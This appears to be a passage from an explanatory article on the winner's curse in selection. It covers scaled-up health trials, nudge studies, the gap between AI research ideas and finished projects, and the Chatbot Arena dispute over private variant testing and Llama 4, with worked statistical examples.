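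The programme's effect fell by about 0.33 standard deviations of the outcome when ordinary staff replaced the experts in the larger trial, compared with 0.02 when experts ran both studies. It fell by about 0.35 when the larger trial withdrew the extra support, and by about 0.34 when it lengthened the programme. In one of the paper's examples, which is not among the 39 pairs, a specialist first taught 19 lessons over ten months. In the later version, ordinary class teachers gave six lessons over seven weeks.

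*Impact of risk of generalizability biases in adult obesity interventions* extended the comparison to 114 pairs. The effect fell by an average of 0.41 when the larger trial removed a feature of this kind, and by 0.15 in pairs that never had one. In *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024) analysed 47 pairs of studies on smoking, alcohol, violence and sexually transmitted infections. The difference between the two groups was smaller, with falls of 0.38 and 0.24 respectively. Even without any of the listed features, the effects in the larger trials were 51% to 67% smaller than in the pilots.

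Selection probably accounts for some of that remaining drop, since a promising pilot makes a large trial easier to fund. Beets and colleagues identified 741 pilot studies but could match only 42 with a larger trial, and those 42 may well have had better results than the rest. These comparisons cannot show exactly how much of the drop comes from selection, because the larger trials may have changed in unreported ways, and programmes that lost their experts may have differed in other respects from those that kept them.

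### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with those tested in 126 trials by two US government teams, which covered 23 million people. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the government nudges.

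DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the journal studies used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Because the two groups tested different nudges, the comparison cannot show how much any particular nudge weakened.

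In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) calculated that the typical journal study could reliably detect effects as small as 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the typical government trial. A result in the typical journal study therefore had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach that level only if luck made its measured effect about three times as large. Researchers and journals published many more of the significant results than the others, and this selection inflated the published effects, much as picking the top score inflates a panel's result.

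### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether expert ratings of research ideas predict how well the research turns out. In an earlier study, experts had scored proposals about language models, some by other experts and some by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out one proposal each, which took 103 hours on average. Reviewers from a similar group of experts then scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed them. The average scores out of 10 were:

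| Measure | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with slightly lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

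According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system had already selected the AI ideas by generating 4,000 per topic, removing duplicates and ranking the rest in a Swiss tournament. An imperfect ranking of so many ideas may favour those that only seem good in writing.

But Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, rather than picking the ones human reviewers had scored highest. Luck in the reviewers' scores should therefore have averaged out, so it cannot easily explain the drop. A second group of experts reading the same proposals would probably have given similarly high scores.

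Many reviewers of the proposals had assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed weak comparisons or high computing costs. The researchers also replaced the human evaluations planned in six of the AI proposals with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems, but it is still hard to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it.

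### Which causes a second panel can detect

A winner can do worse in use than in selection for several reasons, and each needs a different test:

| Cause | Example at the bus company | Simplest test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating noise | The dispatcher was in a cheerful mood | The same panel rates again |
| Individual raters' tastes | The panel happened to include three pun-lovers | New raters |
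| Unrepresentative panel | The whole office likes puns more than passengers do | New raters from the target audience |
| Changed product | A designer shortens the slogan to fit the bus | Target-audience raters who see the final version |
| Changed setting | People see the slogan for two seconds, every day | Real use |

The winning slogan's average has already fallen from 7.8 to 7.2 in the employees' second ratings and to 6.7 with passengers. Suppose the designer then shortens it, and passengers rate the new version 6.4. After a month on the buses, passengers who see it every day rate it 5.9. If the company had only the first and last figures, it would see a drop of 1.9 points but might blame the panel for losses caused by the shortening or the daily repetition.

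A test can imitate some of the real setting. The company could show passengers a photograph of a bus for two seconds and ask what they remember. NBC preferred home viewing for the same reason. But a short test cannot show whether people will tire of a joke. Panelists asked to look closely at a slogan may also like details that nobody on the pavement will notice.

### How to run a confirmatory test

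The company should settle the slogan's typeface, colours and position on the bus before testing it. Brooks advises testing a show in a form as close to the final product as possible, and says that one-line descriptions and demonstration tapes have been poor substitutes for a full pilot.

If the slogan changes substantially after the test, the company should test it again. Beets and colleagues give the same advice for health programmes, though they found no second pilots in their sample. Television networks retest more often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before TV shows air, they have to survive ... The Lab* reports that networks often bring revised episodes back for another test, and may test later episodes to see whether the series is as good as its pilot.

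Before collecting ratings, the company should write down what result would make it adopt the slogan. It might repaint the buses only if passengers rate the new slogan higher than the old one and the difference is statistically significant. If repainting is expensive, the company should also require a minimum lead, such as half a point.

The company should then recruit held-out raters at different stops and times of day. Location can affect scores, as Poltrack found when test audiences in Orlando tended to give higher scores than those in Las Vegas. Regular participants can also become unlike ordinary viewers. According to TVWeek, the testing company ASI therefore barred people from returning to its centres for at least a year.

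Each passenger should rate the old slogan, the new one and two ordinary candidates, in random order. Nobody should tell them which slogan won, because people may give the answer they think the company wants. Many will recognise the old slogan, and familiarity could raise or lower its score. The ordinary candidates are as unfamiliar as the winner, so comparing them with it shows whether it is still better than a typical new slogan.

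The number of passengers depends on the smallest difference that would affect the decision. Each passenger rates both slogans, so leniency cancels out, and the difference between the two ratings has an error variance of 2 × 3.25 = 6.5. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

51 / d²

passengers. This gives 51 passengers for a difference of one point and 204 for half a point.

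In the original example, passengers prefer the old slogan by 7.0 to 6.7. In a test with five passengers, the new slogan would come out ahead about 40% of the time. With 204, this would happen about 5% of the time, and the new slogan would almost never have a statistically significant lead.

If the slogan passes, the company can put it on a few randomly chosen routes before repainting the whole fleet. Measuring the slogan's effect on behavior would take a very large trial. In the government trials that DellaVigna and Linos studied, the average nudge raised take-up from about 17.2% to 18.6%. Reliably detecting a change that small requires about 12,000 people in each group, and more if the company assigns whole routes to each group, because passengers on the same route tend to resemble one another.

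A smaller trial can still reveal serious problems, such as lettering that people cannot read in the rain or a joke that annoys them by the third week. The company should therefore let it run for more than a few days. However, a long test can delay the final release too much. Amazon used to let customers stream and review pilots, which brought the test close to real use, but Fortune (2018) reports that it stopped partly because of such delays.

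If the slogan will appear only on a website, where the company can change it quickly, an A/B test with visitors can replace both the rating test and the trial on the buses.

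## Judging a winning score that someone else reports

Someone who only reads a reported winning score often doesn't know how many candidates the panel rated or how many raters it had, whereas the panel's organiser knows the number of candidates and can bring in new raters. For example, an advertising agency might tell the bus company only that its slogan won 70% of the votes in consumer tests. The best-documented dispute over such a claim concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models now called Arena.

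A visitor to Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. It turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

### The private tests before Llama 4

Companies can also enter unreleased models under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected 5,864 pairs of answers from the site between January and March 2025 by asking the anonymous models who they were. From the replies, they identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

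Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many variants and release only the highest scorer. This is best-of-n selection with whole models as the candidates, and readers of the leaderboard did not know how many variants the company had tested.

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants had an average score of 1200. Publishing only the best of twenty raised the expected score by about 50 points. (This is the figure in the text of the latest version. A summary box there still has about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match.)

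"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the real Chatbot Arena site. The researchers entered the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

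### Arena's reply

Arena, which gave the lower score as 1054, answered that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. Arena is right. The intervals in the paper imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time.

But overlapping intervals do not justify publishing only the higher score. The higher of two such scores is about 6 points too high on average, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell that it is inflated.

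Arena's second objection was to the simulation. It was responding to an earlier version, which it understood to claim a gain of 100 points or more. It said the researchers had drawn random numbers around 1200 with an arbitrary variance that determined the result. In the latest version, Singh and colleagues describe simulating votes and calculating scores from them, but they still had to assume how much the variants truly differ. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real data. After 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the best score was only about 11 points too high.

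Arena also said that this bias fades to zero because new people keep voting. It nevertheless promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected another 2,000 votes.

On fairness, Arena pointed out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena also disputed the paper's figures for the share of open models on the site, though that share doesn't affect whether a winner's score is too high.

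### How much luck can add

A simple calculation can test both sides' figures. Suppose that all the variants are exactly as good as their opponents, that the opponents' scores are known, and that every vote is a coin toss. After v votes, the share that a variant has won has a standard error of 50/√v percentage points. Near an even split, each percentage point is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√v. Multiplying this by k(n), the expected highest of n random draws, gives the average amount by which luck raises the best score:

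| Equal variants | 30 votes each | 300 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 98 | 31 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 127 | 40 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 143 | 45 | 25 | 14 |

For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the result is 14 points, close to Arena's 11. Ties may explain some of the difference, since a tie adds less noise than a win or a loss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case in its appendix, because it uses the upper limit √(2 ln n) in place of k(n). The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck adds, which is 10 to 20 points with thousands of votes for each variant. A lead of 14 points means winning only 52% of the votes.

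Arena's defence depends on those thousands of votes, so it does not help a small panel. If 50 equally good variants got 30 votes each, the best scorer would win about 21 of its 30 and appear roughly 140 points better than its opponents. A panel of five would inflate the score even more, because the same people's tastes recur from vote to vote.

Fresh votes also reduce the bias more slowly than Arena's reply suggests if they are just added to the old ones. Suppose the winner's score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. After 2,000 new votes, three-fifths of the total are still the votes used to select it, so the score remains about 8 points too high. Reducing the error to 1.4 points would take 27,000 new votes. If Arena instead calculated the score from the 2,000 new votes alone, the bias would disappear, but the score would have a standard error of about 8 points.

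Arena has sometimes done this. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, although it did not mention selection as a reason.

A leaderboard with no hidden variants is still subject to the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favours lucky ones even if every model is public and takes the same test once.

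### When the variants really differ

Luck accounts for only part of the 50 points in the simulation. For the best of twenty variants to gain that much, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, but with 3,000 votes each, noise alone would produce one of only about 6. Almost all the rest of the spread must come from real differences between the variants.

In the appendix's example, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the formulas for a panel give the winner an expected lead of 47 points over the average variant, of which 43 are selection gain and 4 are inflation. (The appendix gives a total of about 56 points, from a rougher formula.) Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, that this confuses luck with a real choice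 between better and worse models, and that helping companies choose is part of a benchmark's job.

Arena is right about the winning model's score, which would be nearly accurate in this example. But readers also use the leaderboard to compare companies, and Singh and colleagues have a good point about that use. A company that tests 50 variants gains 43 points over an equally skilled company that enters one. In another of their simulations, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger one this way. The leaderboard would then correctly show which published model voters prefer, but it would mislead readers about which company usually builds better models.

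### A model tuned to the voters

Even a real gain with Arena's voters may not carry over to other people or other uses. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. That version was not the model that people could download. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first attributed the ranking to Maverick itself and then added a correction.

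The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd on April 12. Many models had nearly the same score, so the thirty-place gap between it and the experimental version may exaggerate the difference. But Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and they show a recognisable style of long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, that version fell from second to fifth.

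Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta said the model was a version optimised for chat and that the company experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

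More votes would not have corrected this. Arena's voters really did prefer the experimental version's answers, and another 2,000 voters would probably have done the same. Its score may have accurately measured what those voters liked and still been a poor guide for a programmer who wanted short answers. It was an even poorer guide to the released version, which was a different product.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data helps a model in general or only on similar tasks. They trained one model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena users' requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 66.5% without the Arena data and 65.9% with it. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses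 an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that a model can improve on Arena's kind of request without improving on general knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many points the model would gain on the real leaderboard.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena introduced the promised label, "preliminary", in September 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, applies the label to any released model that Arena first tested anonymously, even if the company tried only one variant. This is broader than the original promise. But the label now stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", and the policy no longer specifies how many.

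Arena still lets companies test several variants, with no fixed limit, and shares the results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither rule. A model can join the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes. With that many votes, the top score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high.

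Arena has a stricter rule for models listed before their full public release. The company must confirm in writing that the listed model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. This would prevent a repeat of the Maverick case through a pre-release listing.

### Questions to ask about a reported winner

The 70% figure alone isn't enough to judge the agency's claim that its slogan won. The bus company should first ask how many slogans the agency tried, including those it dropped early or tested in previous rounds. If the agency tried only one, and that slogan won 21 of 30 votes against the old one, the result is fairly good evidence that the new slogan is better, because coin tosses would do as well only about 2% of the time. If the agency tried fifty, the top scorer would typically get about 21 votes even if all fifty were only as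 good as the old slogan.

An agency may not want to say how many slogans it tried, but the company can work backwards from the winning score. Suppose a slogan won 60 of 100 votes. That is two standard errors above an even split, and k(n) reaches 2 at about 27 candidates. If the agency could plausibly have tried 27 slogans, luck alone might explain the result.

The company also needs to know how many votes each slogan appeared in, since a large total can be misleading. If a contest collects 3,000 votes on pairs drawn from fifty slogans, each slogan appears in only 120 votes on average. The company should also ask how many people voted, since 120 votes from the same six people reflect only six people's tastes.

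Next, the company should find out whether the 70% came from the same people who chose the slogan. If it did, the company should ask for a score from new raters alone. If the agency has combined new votes with the old ones, it should be able to separate them. If it kept no record of which votes were new, the company should treat the combined score as inflated.

A reported score depends on who the raters were and what they saw. The agency's own staff may share tastes that passengers don't, and people who judged a slogan on a screen may not have seen the version that will go on the buses. The way raters vote can also favour some candidates. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new type of contest and had to correct for two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.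 Collecting more votes of the same kind would have made the biased scores look more certain without correcting them.

Finally, the company should ask for the losing slogans' scores, which can show how much of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the agency tested ten slogans against the old one, with 100 different people voting on each. Luck alone would give the ten results a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is also about 5, the agency has no evidence that its winner is better than the other nine. If it is 10, luck accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and the company can expect roughly three-quarters of the winner's lead over the average slogan to remain with similar new voters. The company cannot make this calculation if the agency reveals only the winning score.
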